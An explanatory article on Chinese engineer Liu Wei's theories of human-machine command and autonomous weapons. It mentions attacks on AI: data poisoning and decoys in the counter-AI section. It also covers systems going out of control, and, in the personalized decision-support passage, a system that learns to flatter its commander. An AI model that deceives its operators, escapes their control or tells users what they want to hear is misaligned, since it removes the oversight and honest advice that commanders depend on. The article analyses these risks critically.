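# Liu Wei on military AI, intelligentized warfare and human–machine command

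## Who Liu Wei is and what he means by military intelligence

Liu Wei (刘伟) is a Chinese engineer and a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications who studies how people and machines think and decide together. Much of his work concerns war, in particular who should make a commander's decisions once artificial intelligence (AI) can sort battlefield information faster than any staff of officers. Liu thinks the officer and the machine should make them together. He holds that intelligence on the battlefield comes from commanders, machines and their surroundings working as one system. He doubts that an autonomous weapon (one that selects and attacks targets without further human action) or an AI commander (a program that makes a commander's decisions) can replace human judgment.

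He came to this view from engineering. His doctorate, from Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (Beihang), is in man-machine-environment system engineering, the study of how to fit operators, equipment and working conditions to one another, for example in a cockpit. He was later a visiting scholar at Cambridge, and in *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* (Liu, 2023) he dates his unease about machine learning to his return in October 2013. He accepted that the technique was useful but feared it would hold back the study of intelligence itself. He found support in Michael I. Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher who prefers to speak of augmenting human intelligence and regards most of today's AI as clever automation.

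According to the author biography on Everand, an e-book service, Liu is vice chairman of the cognitive branch of China's command-and-control association and an expert in the AI group of Tsinghua University's center for strategy and security. He has also taken part in a US–China dialogue on AI and in the Xiangshan Forum, the security conference that China hosts in Beijing. His writing is best read as an academic's advice to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), since none of these roles makes him its spokesman.

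Liu discusses war most fully in his 2023 book, which has four chapters on military intelligence, counter-AI (disabling, misleading or seeing through an opponent's AI), deep situation awareness (joining the facts of a situation to judgments of what matters in it) and autonomy. He also writes for the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, where *关于智能的思考* ("Thoughts on intelligence"; Liu, 2026) defines his main terms more neatly than the book does and applies them to a battlefield commander.

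The book appears to be a rough translation of a 2021 Chinese book with the same subtitle, "Beyond Artificial Intelligence". For instance, a list of the steps of command has "accusations" after "decision-making", presumably because the Chinese was 指控, which is short for "command and control" but can also mean "to accuse". Liu uses "military intelligence" to mean the combined thinking (智能) of people and machines in combat, not the gathering of secrets, for which Chinese has another word (情报). The book is also older than its date suggests. Its first chapter starts from the events of 2020, and the AI he tends to argue against is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go.

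### Intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the term China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses for war in which AI shapes the fighting. The idea became more prominent in October 2017, when Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th congress that the PLA would speed up "military intelligentization". The "form of warfare" (战争形态) is an official category in China. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) explain in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* that the PLA and the Party leadership define it and base the country's military strategy on it. The current guidelines still name informatized warfare, which depends on networks and information. Intelligentized warfare is therefore a forecast, and Liu is writing about a kind of war that nobody has yet fought in full.

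He places it at the end of the usual sequence of three stages. Liu separates them by what each one runs on and by how it makes an army stronger:

| Stage | Material basis | Source of added strength | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanization | Engines, petrochemical energy, other physical equipment | Better single weapons, in new generations and larger numbers | Firepower, speed, range, protection |
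| Informatization | Computers, networks and their software | Links between weapons, so that information directs matter and energy | The right information at the right time and place |
| Intelligentization | Large amounts of data, parallel computing, AI algorithms | A combat system that learns and improves by rapid iteration | A higher "intelligence quotient" for weapons, command systems and the whole force, along with reliability and controllability |

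Chinese strategists disagree about how sharply intelligentization breaks with informatization. Iida describes their debate in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a January 2022 article from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University expect a break on the scale of gunpowder or the steam engine. Wang Li, who works for a Chinese electronics group, thinks intelligentization inherits and develops what informatization began. Liu is closer to Wang, since he treats information technology as the precursor and foundation of the third stage.

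Most of his examples are American. He describes "algorithm warfare", the Pentagon's 2017 term for using software to sift more surveillance data than analysts can handle, and "mosaic warfare", a plan to combine many cheap sensors and weapons in changing patterns. He also goes back to 1961, when President Kennedy asked the US military to improve its command and control. The Pentagon's research agency, now DARPA, gave the problem to Joseph Licklider, who believed in a "symbiosis" of man and machine. According to Liu, the agency then treated human–machine interaction as central to command and did not chase the services' immediate requests. This history supports his case, but the same chapter lists decades of DARPA spending on autonomous vehicles and robots, including a new research field for autonomy in 2014, which fits his case less well.

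### Where other Chinese writers put the human

Many other writers share Liu's view that people should stay in command. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, written for CNA, an American research organization, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 in six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA. Most of the writers expected humans to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely because war would become too fast and complex for humans.

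The Chinese articles that Iida examined show how such a division might work. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science sort decisions into three levels:

- In tactical matters such as air defense, missile defense and network defense, they would give command authority to AI, because human reactions are too slow. They make exceptions for politically sensitive cases, special objectives and complex surroundings.
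- In a campaign, AI could take over part of the planning, the choice of targets and the allocation of resources.
- At the strategic level, people should decide when to begin and end combat and should control any weapon that could kill on a large scale, however good the technology becomes.

Li Minghai, of the National Defense University, goes further, expecting that advances in neural networks could one day allow strategic decisions with no human involvement.

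The majority view's popularity is limited evidence that it is correct, since several of the reasons behind it have little to do with what machines can do. Pollpeter and Kerrigan noticed the influence of Marxist and Maoist teaching, in which people decide the outcome of wars whatever their weapons. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, found that one of the defining principles of the Chinese debate is "the primacy of Party-led human control". A party that wants to keep control of its army has reason to distrust even an excellent AI commander. Some of the writers in the CNA survey do argue from capability, pointing out that machines lack ingenuity and flexibility or that AI copes badly with new situations. Such practical doubts are common too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to identify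 the obstacles that officers, defense engineers and academics saw to developing and using military AI. Liu also argues from capability, and he contributes a theory of what exactly machines lack.

### Why it is more than the military plus AI

Liu's theory starts by defining military intelligence to include both processing facts by consistent rules, which machines do well, and human scheming against an adversary. He writes that it "is not military + artificial intelligence", and he also refuses to equate it with unmanned or autonomous systems. An army could have many such systems and still misread its enemy. Liu uses "unmanned" to describe how far equipment can complete scheduled tasks without an operator, and "autonomous" to describe how far something is free of outside control.

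His main reason is that war involves an opponent. As he sees it, civilian AI provides a service and succeeds when it meets its user's needs, while military intelligence has to defeat the intentions of someone who is trying to do the same in return. A program that plans delivery routes has to deal with ice and traffic, but no one is trying to fool it. An enemy column can leave decoys on one road and take another under radio silence. Liu thinks faster and more precise machines can make an army less safe because the enemy can "hide the truth and show the false", so he wants human experts to stay involved.

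The contrast is overdrawn. Spam filters and fraud detectors are civilian products, and people try to deceive them every day. Much military software, such as programs for scheduling repairs or moving supplies, mostly handles problems that don't involve an enemy. AlphaGo itself had opponents who thought hard. Liu's remark about AlphaGo suggests a better distinction. The program pursued a fixed goal (more territory than the other player) under fixed rules. In war, an opponent can change what the contest is about, and no rules limit him to moves that a designer foresaw.

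Liu finds the whole system in Sun Tzu's saying about knowing the enemy and oneself. The English edition has "your friends" where the Chinese has 己, "oneself". Liu broadens each term. "Knowing" includes human and machine perception, the "enemy" includes the opponent's equipment and surroundings, and "oneself" consists of people, machines and environment together. He calls the joint arrangement human–machine hybrid intelligence (人机融合智能), in which human judgment and machine computation each do what they do better. He uses three contrasts to distinguish what each does better.

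### Calculation and suanji

Calculation (计算, *jisuan*) and suanji (算计) are written with the same two characters in opposite order, a play on words that is lost in English. Calculation means processing facts by rules. Liu describes it in the 2026 article as regular, certain and logical, so that anyone who knows the input and the rules can predict the output. People use suanji when rules or information run out. They reason by analogy, guess how others will react, weigh interests and hide their own intentions. In everyday Chinese the word suggests plotting against somebody, and Liu intends that meaning.

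Liu illustrates the difference between calculation and *suanji* with a commander in the field. Using radar, satellites and other sensors to locate both sides and report the weather is calculation. The commander uses *suanji* when he changes his tactics because of what the enemy may be about to do. Liu considers the two compatible, and *suanji* can grow out of calculation, as when a board-game player starts by memorizing recorded games and eventually develops a feel for the position. He calls the union of the two *jisuanji* (计算计), which sounds almost like the ordinary Chinese word for a computer.

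English translations of suanji tend to lose its sense of plotting. The book's preface explains it as "internal processing", and the English abstract of the 2026 article uses "calculative rationality". The book's translation comes closest by mistake, in a discussion of the three American "offset strategies", which were plans to outweigh a rival's military strength with better technology. There it once uses "offset suanji" in place of "offset strategy".

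Liu writes that today's AI has dealt only with calculation and may be incapable of anything else. Yet he counts as suanji a medical system that predicts the course of an illness and suggests treatments, and in one sentence he appears to credit deep learning models with suanji when they meet unfamiliar tasks. If the definition includes prediction and flexible responses, machines already do some suanji, and Liu's claim about what they lack would have to rest on the narrower part of the idea, which is weighing purposes and another mind's intentions.

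### Fact and value

The second contrast comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked whether statements about what ought to be can follow from statements about what is. Liu applies this question to machines in the preface, where he writes that AI "has (visible) facts but no (useable) value". It can establish what is true or false, but people still have to judge what is right, wrong or worth doing.

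Liu observes that a fixed target in war hardly changes over time, but its value does. For example, a drone can confirm that a bridge is standing and that trucks are using it, but whether to destroy it depends on which army will need to cross next week, on the civilians who rely on it and on what the war is meant to achieve. The bridge's value can change within days, from the most important target in the province to one the attacker may be defending.

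Hume's question does not fully support Liu's conclusion. People cannot deduce their values from facts either, but they get values from elsewhere and can write some of them into a machine as goals and limits, such as an order never to strike a hospital. The bridge example does show that such instructions go out of date during the fighting, so somebody has to keep revising them. Liu often names responsibility alongside facts and values, which strengthens his position because whoever revises the instructions may also have to answer for the result.

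### Function and ability

Liu distinguishes function from ability. Hammers, cars and robots have functions, meaning that they are useful to somebody but have no aims of their own. Ability belongs to living things that take the initiative in pursuing a goal. Liu thinks much of the disappointment with AI comes from people who acquire a function and expect an ability. He argues that the future of military intelligence lies in a capable whole made of software, hardware and "wetware" (the human brain).

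He also uses the contrast to divide labor. An outside demand hands out functions, as when a planner assigns image sorting to a computer, whereas the sharing of abilities is active and starts from within. (The English switches here between "capacity" and "capability", probably for a single Chinese word.)

This contrast is the least useful of the three for making a practical decision. Liu defines ability so that only living things can have it, so no machine's performance, however good, could count against his claim. A general choosing between an officer and a program would want to know whether the program still works when the goal changes halfway through or the enemy does something the program's designers never imagined.

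## The commander and the machine: how Liu Wei would share command decisions

Liu wants officers and programs to work on the same decision, so that a general does not have to choose between them. His precedent is Licklider's "symbiosis" of man and machine, which he credits with much of the Pentagon's later research, including ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) had already explained the idea. Using a computer at the time meant preparing a job and waiting for the result, and Licklider asked readers to imagine directing a battle that way. A commander would describe his problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take 47 seconds to calculate an answer and produce a sheet of numbers 20 feet long. Licklider wanted a computer that could take part in the thinking during the battle.

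Licklider's paper only partly supports Liu. Licklider also wanted computers to help formulate problems, a job Liu gives mostly to people. He expected the partnership to be temporary, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would do best together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which by Licklider's reckoning left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. The 1980 estimate was much too early, but Licklider's work still doesn't support Liu's claim that "the future belongs to human beings" however AI develops.

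### Deep situation awareness

A commander needs to know what is going on before deciding anything. Liu starts from Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness. Endsley, an American engineer who became chief scientist of the US Air Force in 2013, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means as a whole, and predicting what will happen next. A pilot might notice a dot on the radar, recognize it as a hostile fighter and expect it to turn toward him.

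Liu adds values to this model. Positions, times and other objective data form a chain of facts, while the commander's expectations and sense of what matters form a chain of values. In deep situation awareness, the two chains form a "double helix". The machine computes the facts (calculation), and the human uses the values to guide decisions (suanji). Values come from purposes, which Liu sorts into near, middle and far, and the far ones matter most. Sinking a ferry might serve the near purpose of destroying enemy trucks and the middle purpose of holding a river, but it would be a mistake if it made the far purpose, a ceasefire, impossible.

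The comparison with DNA is shaky because facts do not determine values the way each base on one strand of DNA determines its partner on the other. Liu's own use of Hume implies this, and he admits that no country has worked out how to match facts and values.

Liu also changes how he classifies the parts of situation awareness. The Chinese term, 态势感知, has four characters, which he defines as state, trend, sense and percept. In the chapter on military intelligence, state and trend are objective, while sense and percept belong to the value chain. A later chapter sketches a model based on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence while keeping some memory of what came before. In this model, he represents state by salience (how much something stands out), trend by value, sense by response time and percept by accuracy. Trend has moved to the value side, and percept can now be judged right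 or wrong. The later version is more useful because researchers can measure response time and accuracy.

Liu thinks experienced people often skip the middle of Endsley's sequence and go straight from taking in information to acting on it, much as someone can walk, chew gum, chat and open an umbrella without planning the order. He calls this a "leapfrog" phenomenon. It requires a clear task, concentrated attention and long training. Experts also take in less information than novices but pick out the parts that matter. In an emergency that does not fit their training, they have to go back to reasoning from the current situation.

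The idea is plausible. The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar when he studied how fire commanders make decisions. Liu says his version comes from simulation experiments and on-site investigation, but he does not report who took part, what they did or how often their leaps were correct.

### Who goes first

In Liu's account, either the human or the machine can start the work. When a problem is messy, a human can first narrow it down so that the machine's speed and precision become useful. When there is too much data, the machine can first sort it into a few areas for a human to analyze. He thinks a real partnership would keep switching between the two approaches.

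In an invented example, a commander is defending a river and his sensors report 640 tracks overnight. The machine merges duplicates, leaving 400 objects, and filters out 310 as civilian traffic. It compares the other 90 with known attack patterns and lists three possible enemy plans: a crossing at the northern bridge (60 percent), a crossing at the southern ford (30 percent) or a withdrawal (10 percent).

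The commander asks which of these the enemy wants him to see. He notices that 65 of the 90 objects point to the bridge, and that 40 of those are radios that came on within the same hour, beside a road his drones can easily watch. An army planning a surprise would probably have kept its radios off. He narrows the problem by asking the machine where the enemy could hide bridging equipment, which is harder to fake than a radio signal. It lists four places, and a drone finds bridging trucks at one of them, near the ford. If he thinks this discovery is three times as likely when the ford is the real target, the odds between the two crossings move from two to one for the bridge to three to two for the ford.

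The commander's question mattered most in this example, but the example doesn't show that only a person could have asked it. A programmer could tell the machine to check every plan for evidence that an enemy could easily stage. Chinese researchers are already building programs to infer what an enemy intends. *Single Target Situational Awareness in Naval Warfare Based on Environmental Feature Fusion* describes a neural network that does this for a single target at sea, and the network was more accurate when it combined information about the surroundings with changes over time. This result is a problem for any simple rule that machines handle facts and people handle intentions, though it is weaker evidence about an enemy who knows how the network works and behaves accordingly.

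In his chapter on autonomy, Liu also writes that people tend to accept a system's assessment and then fit their own knowledge around it, so bad advice makes their decisions worse. He thinks a program helps more when it criticizes a decision that a person has already made. He cites no study for this, but if he is right, it is a serious problem for the commander at the river, who starts with "60 percent" in his head. The commander could write down his own guess before looking at the machine's list and then ask the machine to criticize it, though that still would not tell him whether the 310 objects it dismissed were really civilian.

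Adding more advisers can create a different problem. Suppose the intelligence officer thinks the bridge is most likely, then the ford, then withdrawal. The machine ranks the ford first, then withdrawal, then the bridge, and the deputy commander ranks withdrawal first, then the bridge, then the ford. Two of the three rank the bridge above the ford, two rank the ford above withdrawal, and two rank withdrawal above the bridge, so the group's ranking is circular even though each member's is consistent. Liu mentions this problem, known as Condorcet's paradox, and concludes that a group should combine its shared picture with the awareness of individuals. The paradox is a good argument for having one commander, although that commander could in principle be a machine.

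*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese review that cites Liu's later work, divides labor between people and machines according to how uncertain the task is. It would have people lead when a task is open-ended and highly uncertain, machines lead when it is less so, and the two work as equals when their strengths complement each other. This is easier to apply than a division between facts and values, but someone has to judge how uncertain the situation is, and a good decoy makes it look more certain than it is.

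### Three sources of uncertainty

Liu does not expect either order of work to clear what Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, described as fog. He names three reasons why it will persist:

- People and machines both have limited information at any given time and place. People under pressure misread more of it, and computers struggle to understand and predict from unstructured data that cross several domains.
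- The information needed for a decision is scattered across "time, space, and emotion". Some of it stays out of reach, and the physical data that machines collect are hard to combine with what people know.
- War is nonlinear and full of surprises, so formal reasoning from fixed axioms cannot keep up.

The point about unstructured data is the most dated, because AI models can now work with written reports, images and speech together. The point about surprises also applies to people, since staff officers' plans fail when something unexpected happens. Its criticism of AI applies to an older kind, as most current systems learn patterns from examples and do not reason from axioms. The remaining difficulty is combining a sensor's data with an officer's knowledge, which Liu treats as a research problem in its own right.

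### Two problems Liu calls unsolved

The first problem is how to represent tactical knowledge in a form that people and machines can share. Officers learn tactics, weapons and topography, and they have their own ways of describing preparations, fire plans and fighting in progress. If a commander orders a unit to "secure" a crossing, he may mean that it should occupy both banks, keep the enemy out of range or just keep the bridge intact. A machine would have to work out what he meant from the task, the enemy and the terrain. Liu doubts that programmers could list every possibility in advance, so he wants an "elastic" knowledge base that learns from the battlefield and discards outdated information.

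Language models have made part of this easier. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, describe a command-and-control model that answers questions in military terms. Asked how a commander reaches a decision, it begins with analyzing the other side, then assessing the situation and drawing up plans. The terms are right, but using them doesn't show that the model can apply them, so Liu would test whether it can connect them to a particular river and enemy. Li and colleagues still list the "semantic gap" between human thinking and machine representations among the field's open problems, along with how to reassign tasks as conditions change.

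Liu's other unsolved problem is decision support that suits a particular commander. Commanders have different styles, so he thinks an effective system has to be personal. But he wants it to do more than adapt to the commander's habits. Its advice might add to the commander's thinking or completely contradict it, and the commander and the system would improve together through practice and feedback.

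Liu does not say how he would choose the feedback the system learns from, and the choice is difficult. If the system learns from which suggestions the commander accepts, it will probably learn to agree with him. It would become cautious if he was cautious, and an enemy who had studied him could predict them both. Judging advice by results would be better, but real battles are rare, and a bad plan can succeed by luck. The remaining option is to use exercises, in which the organizers could record the commander's choice and the machine's objection and then play out both courses of action.

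### How far the AlphaGo argument goes

If these are engineering problems, better machines might eventually solve them. Liu expects a more lasting limit, and he bases this largely on AlphaGo. He argues that such programs learn correlations under closed conditions, whereas people at war have to learn in an open environment where correlations and causes are mixed together.

Go is "closed" because its goal and rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. Liu's chapter on counter-AI contrasts it with poker and mahjong, in which players cannot see one another's hands. Hidden information did not stop Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, from beating four leading poker professionals in 2017. AI also no longer needs a fixed list of moves, since a user can give a language model a new goal in ordinary words and change it partway through a task.

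The strongest part of the argument is about the fixed goal. A program that has learned to take territory cannot learn from the game whether the territory is worth having. In war that can be the main question, and governments, generals and allies may answer it differently.

Liu is right that winning at Go is poor evidence that a machine could command an army, though it doesn't show that a machine couldn't. Human officers have a similar problem, since the PLA last fought a major war in 1979 and nearly all its serving commanders learned their trade in exercises with rules set by someone else. Their lifetime's experience of people who bluff, panic and change their minds is a real advantage, but Liu would need to show how much of it carries over to battle.

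### Dependence and time pressure

Liu accepts that commanders will need machines. He writes that human brains alone cannot process battlefield data quickly and accurately enough, and that people and machines will "inevitably" come to depend on each other once machines start helping.

The pressure to share command decisions with machines comes from the speed of war. According to an article in PLA Daily (2021), the Chinese military's newspaper, the time needed to observe, orient, decide and act fell from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones were finding and striking targets almost at once. The article concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look slow and dull.

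These figures exaggerate the problem for senior commanders. The 2020 example is about striking a target, while a general deciding whether to open a second front still has hours or days. But if the cycle takes 10 minutes, and collecting data and sending orders takes seven, the commander has three minutes to question a recommendation that a machine produced in seconds.

Whether the commander should question the machine depends on how well he can tell good recommendations from bad ones. If the machine is right in 90 out of 100 decisions, a commander with time to think might correct five of its 10 mistakes and spoil two of its 90 good decisions, for a total of 93 good decisions. In a hurry, he might correct one and spoil five, for a total of 86, which is worse than leaving the machine alone. The more accurate the machine is, the harder it is for him to improve on it. At 90 percent accuracy, he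 has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a bad recommendation as to spoil a good one, and at 99 percent, more than 99 times as likely.

Liu could fairly object that this treats all mistakes as equal. An enemy who can fool the machine will save the trick for the most important day of the war, and a commander who saw through it might justify many unhelpful interventions. But he would have to be most skeptical after months in which the machine was nearly always right. Dependence on the machine becomes dangerous at that point, and Liu says little about how to prevent it. Regular exercises without the machine, or with one the organizers have secretly corrupted, would at least show whether the commander could still manage.

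Human judgment is more useful when people can apply it early. Before the fighting starts, a commander can decide what he is trying to achieve, which losses he will accept and which targets are off limits, and the machine can work within those decisions when there is no time to consult him. The leapfrog phenomenon might also let him contribute in the last three minutes, but it is fast because it relies on familiar patterns, which an enemy can imitate.

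### Whether anyone has tested it

Liu's book includes no measured trial of his design. He presents deep situation awareness as a framework and says the next step is to test whether it is effective and reliable in particular situations. He does not compare a commander alone, a machine alone and the two together, the comparison his argument most needs. He cannot assume that the pair would do better than either alone, because he warns that a badly integrated pair decides less efficiently.

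He is harder on other people's systems. He says DARPA's "Dark green" did not achieve the expected results, partly because its mechanism was vague and it dealt only with facts. He presumably means Deep Green, a program to help commanders by simulating how a battle might develop. He gives no data to support his criticism, and a critic could call his own double helix vague too.

Another Chinese group, Li Chaochao and colleagues (2025), tried something similar in *Dark Situation Evaluating*. They used augmented reality to combine a machine's calculations with human judgment on an electronic sand table, a model for rehearsing operations. Users planned support work for aircraft on a carrier, and the researchers report that the decisions were better than those made with conventional situation awareness. The result is encouraging for Liu's general approach, but it does not test his main reason for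 keeping the commander, because support work on a carrier is mostly a problem of schedules and equipment, with no enemy trying to mislead the people doing it.

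## Autonomous weapons and deception: why Liu Wei distrusts machines that fight alone

Liu distrusts machines that fight alone mainly because of the risk of deception. An enemy trying to deceive a commander has to fool someone who can ask questions, but a weapon that chooses its own targets may have nobody nearby to ask them. Liu also thinks armies exaggerate when they call these machines autonomous.

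### What Liu counts as autonomous

Liu traces "autonomy" to the Greek for someone who gives laws to himself. An automated system follows rules that allow no deviation, while an autonomous one has authority from a person to choose its own actions within set limits, based on what it knows about the world, its own condition and the situation. It should also cope with events that nobody programmed it to expect. An unmanned machine may still be following a script. Liu reserves the term "military intelligence" for people and machines working together.

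Liu writes that the autonomy of current military systems amounts to advanced automation for times when communications are weak or cut. A drone that flies a fixed route to fixed coordinates to destroy an air-defense radar is unmanned and automated. If the enemy jams its radio link, and it finds its own way around a storm and locates a radar that has moved, most armies would call it autonomous, but Liu would not. The drone compares signals with patterns it already has. It does not assess whether the radar is still worth destroying, or whether the enemy left it switched on as a distraction.

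But Liu does not keep to one definition. In the same chapter he writes that an autonomous system "has free will" and that a machine's autonomy is "just an analogy". If free will is the test, no existing weapon is autonomous, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover nothing. The definition based on delegated authority is more useful because it requires people to specify what they have delegated and within what limits. A glossary from CISS (2024), the Tsinghua center whose AI group includes Liu, is similarly practical. It describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence on people and outside resources, and calls for people to keep the ability to intervene as weapons become more autonomous.

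His model of autonomy is a cycle of sensing, judging, deciding and acting. Liu objects to grading machines by their "level" of autonomy, since a drone might navigate alone, suggest a target and then wait for permission to fire, which puts it on several levels at once. He would instead have designers look at three things:

- who performs each task, from the person flying the drone up to the mission commander
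- how that division changes during the mission
- what an improvement in one place costs elsewhere, for example when a system tuned for the expected mission adapts badly to a surprise

This closely follows a framework the Pentagon's Defense Science Board published in 2012, so it is established engineering advice and draws little on his theory of suanji.

### The deception argument

Liu's case against leaving a machine to fight alone can be set out in four steps:

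1. War rewards deceit, so a capable enemy will try to mislead whoever or whatever makes the decisions.
2. An enemy can fool a machine faster, and with worse results, when it calculates faster and more exactly.
3. Expert people can notice deceit that calculation misses.
4. Expert people must therefore stay involved.

The first step is easy to accept, but the second is doubtful as a general rule. Liu writes that simple calculation can be faster and more accurate but also "more dangerous, and more gullible". A faster processor does not make a wrong identification more likely; it mainly leaves people less time to notice one. A more precise sensor may also expose a decoy that a less precise one would miss.

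He gives a better reason in his chapter on counter-AI. A program learns from examples that its builders assume are typical, and they rarely test the assumption. Civilian builders have plenty of data and fairly stable conditions, but battlefield data are scarce and the enemy tries to disguise itself.

There is another reason, which Liu does not give. Copies of a program make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 drones run a program that falls for one type of decoy in 10, while each of 50 pilots has a 30 percent chance of falling for any decoy. Against decoys chosen at random, an average of five drones and 15 pilots will attack the wrong thing, so the program looks three times better. But an enemy who learns which decoys work will use only those. Then all 50 drones attack the wrong thing, and still only about 15 of the pilots. (Real pilots share training and briefings, so their mistakes would be less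 independent than this.)

Liu mostly assumes the third step, though enemies deceive people too. In 1944 the Allies persuaded experienced German commanders that the main landing in France would come near Calais, and the Germans kept divisions there for weeks after the Normandy landings.

A weaker version of his argument holds if different tricks fool people and machines. Liu suggests something like this when he writes that each can learn from the other's errors. If 10 percent of decoys fool the program, 30 percent fool an officer and their mistakes are unrelated, only 3 percent will fool both. If the officer just accepts the program's answer, as Liu warns that people tend to do, the figure goes back to 10 percent. So the officer needs his own source of information and enough time to use it. This is a reason to have an independent check, which a second program of a different design could partly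 provide, though it might well have learned from the same scarce data.

### When the link is cut

The enemy can also cut the officer off from the weapon by jamming the radio. The weapon then has to act alone, turn back or fail. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), argued that autonomous weapons may be the only way to fight in some domains and in "flash wars", which move too fast for people to follow.

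How much this objection matters depends on the weapon. A ship with 20 seconds to stop an incoming missile may sink if its defenses need human permission to fire. The drone hunting a radar can usually return without attacking, and the army loses only one mission. Liu does not draw this distinction, but his argument is much stronger for the drone. Having a person at the scene would not always help, either. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer cut off in the Philippines, kept fighting until 1974, partly because he thought leaflets announcing the end of the war were an enemy trick.

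Liu still wants engineers to work on such machines. The abilities he wants developed include detecting sudden threats and obstacles in real time, replacing a plan when it fails, learning with less supervision, following spoken orders and coordinating groups of unmanned vehicles. He points out that planning software can coordinate thousands of machines in real time, which people cannot do, and that the machines can sometimes coordinate without a network. He also warns that designers have no tools to predict whether a fleet of cheap unmanned vehicles will behave correctly after a sudden change in its surroundings.

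Liu makes trust depend on fairly specific features. A machine should detect when it is outside the conditions it was built for or when its GPS position is false. It should show people what it is doing, make its next steps predictable, let people correct or stop it, and keep a tamper-proof record of its reasons. Its users need to know when to rely on it, and if it learns, they have to keep checking it because it may change after its original tests. Several of these safeguards fail when the communication link breaks, since nobody can watch or stop a drone that is out of contact. The drone could still detect that something was wrong and turn back, and a designer who took Liu's argument seriously would probably make that the default for attacking drones.

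Liu also expects autonomous decision-making to appear gradually as unmanned systems improve, making command systems much faster at perceiving, understanding and predicting. He calls autonomy the eventual destination of control engineering, but says people will have to help with most tasks "for a long time".

These views are consistent if he means that people will delegate more tasks while still setting the purposes and limits. They are harder to reconcile with his claim that the future belongs to human beings however AI develops. The phrase "for a long time" leaves open the possibility that machines will one day detect deceit better than officers do. The deception argument would then favor the machine, and Liu would have to rely on values and responsibility instead.

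### Counter-AI

If machines are easy to fool, an army has a reason to fool its opponent's machines. Liu defines counter-AI (反人工智能) as the theory, methods and technology for countering an opponent's AI, with people and machines cooperating. It targets the data the AI uses, the algorithms that turn data into conclusions, and the hardware. The aim may be to disable, mislead or see through the AI, and also to strike back. The AI also loses much of its value if the opponent stops trusting it, even if it still works.

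The definition is very broad. Liu's American examples include Compass, a 2018 DARPA program for working out an opponent's real purpose from ambiguous actions. This work is close to ordinary intelligence analysis, and the program gives software part of the job that his theory assigns to people. He also exaggerates how established the field was. He opens by saying every military power regards counter-AI as its most important future technology, then admits that the US military had not explicitly adopted the concept.

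China's army has since put the idea into its training. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes PLA troops learning to mislead an opponent's AI as part of "counter-AI warfare". The Defense One article opens with a night exercise in the Gobi Desert, where one side appeared to destroy the other's artillery but had fallen into a trap. Leaders also drill their teams to spot when their own machines are wrong. This supports Liu's wish to keep people involved, but it suggests that they need practice before they can catch a machine's mistakes.

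Counter-AI can also hurt its user. Liu warns that such a system usually follows its data without understanding why it should act. A slight distortion in its training data could stay hidden until it caused a serious military error, and an enemy could introduce the distortion on purpose. An attacker also needs only one success. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is about 63 percent.

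Most of Liu's recommendations are sensible precautions:

- Keep people and machines in the system together, and revise the principles of command to suit.
- Study the opponent's autonomous systems and how he uses them, as well as one's own.
- Run war games with many scenarios, opponents and allies.
- Keep monitoring a system's behavior after testing, and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them.
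- Write stricter standards for military algorithms and update them as the technology changes.

The organizers of the war games could also make the comparison missing from his book by trying to deceive a machine alone, an officer alone, and the two together.

### Accidental attack and loss of control

Liu's most serious warnings are about weapons that start a fight nobody wanted. Decisions at machine speed make a crisis harder to manage. A system may attack to avoid what it has classed as a threat, even when relations between the two countries are stable, and the false alarm may then influence the decisions of the people in charge. He adds that intelligent weapons could go out of control and attack "intentionally or unintentionally", which is inconsistent with his view that machines have no intentions. The danger exists even without intention, because two ships' defenses could each treat the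 other's reaction as an attack and exchange fire before either captain has understood the first alarm.

Other Chinese writers share these fears, and China's defense ministry again raised concerns about losing control in March 2026. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, found Chinese analysts worried that AI would leave less time for decisions and produce bad assessments from insufficient or biased data. Some see a risk of nuclear war, because an enemy could manipulate the system and neither side can easily tell why the other's AI made a recommendation.

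Liu proposes speeding up research on counter-AI so that a country can defend itself against AI weapons that attack by accident. But he acknowledges that other countries may mistake a defensive improvement for preparation to attack, which could lead to a new rivalry between great powers. In a crisis, interfering with an opponent's AI might look like the start of a war. Counter-AI also doesn't address faults in a country's own weapons. The safeguards in Liu's discussion of trust, especially the ability to stop a machine, are more relevant to those faults.

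### A ban, legal limits or better design

Liu does not appear to have called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the book he wants people to "jointly define the game rules of future wars" and to keep intelligent weapons, like nuclear and biochemical ones, from getting out of control. He warns that counter-AI weapons could undermine humanitarian principles and set off an arms race, which he thinks only cooperation among all countries can prevent. But he does not say what the rules should forbid, and his detailed proposals cover design, testing and military standards.

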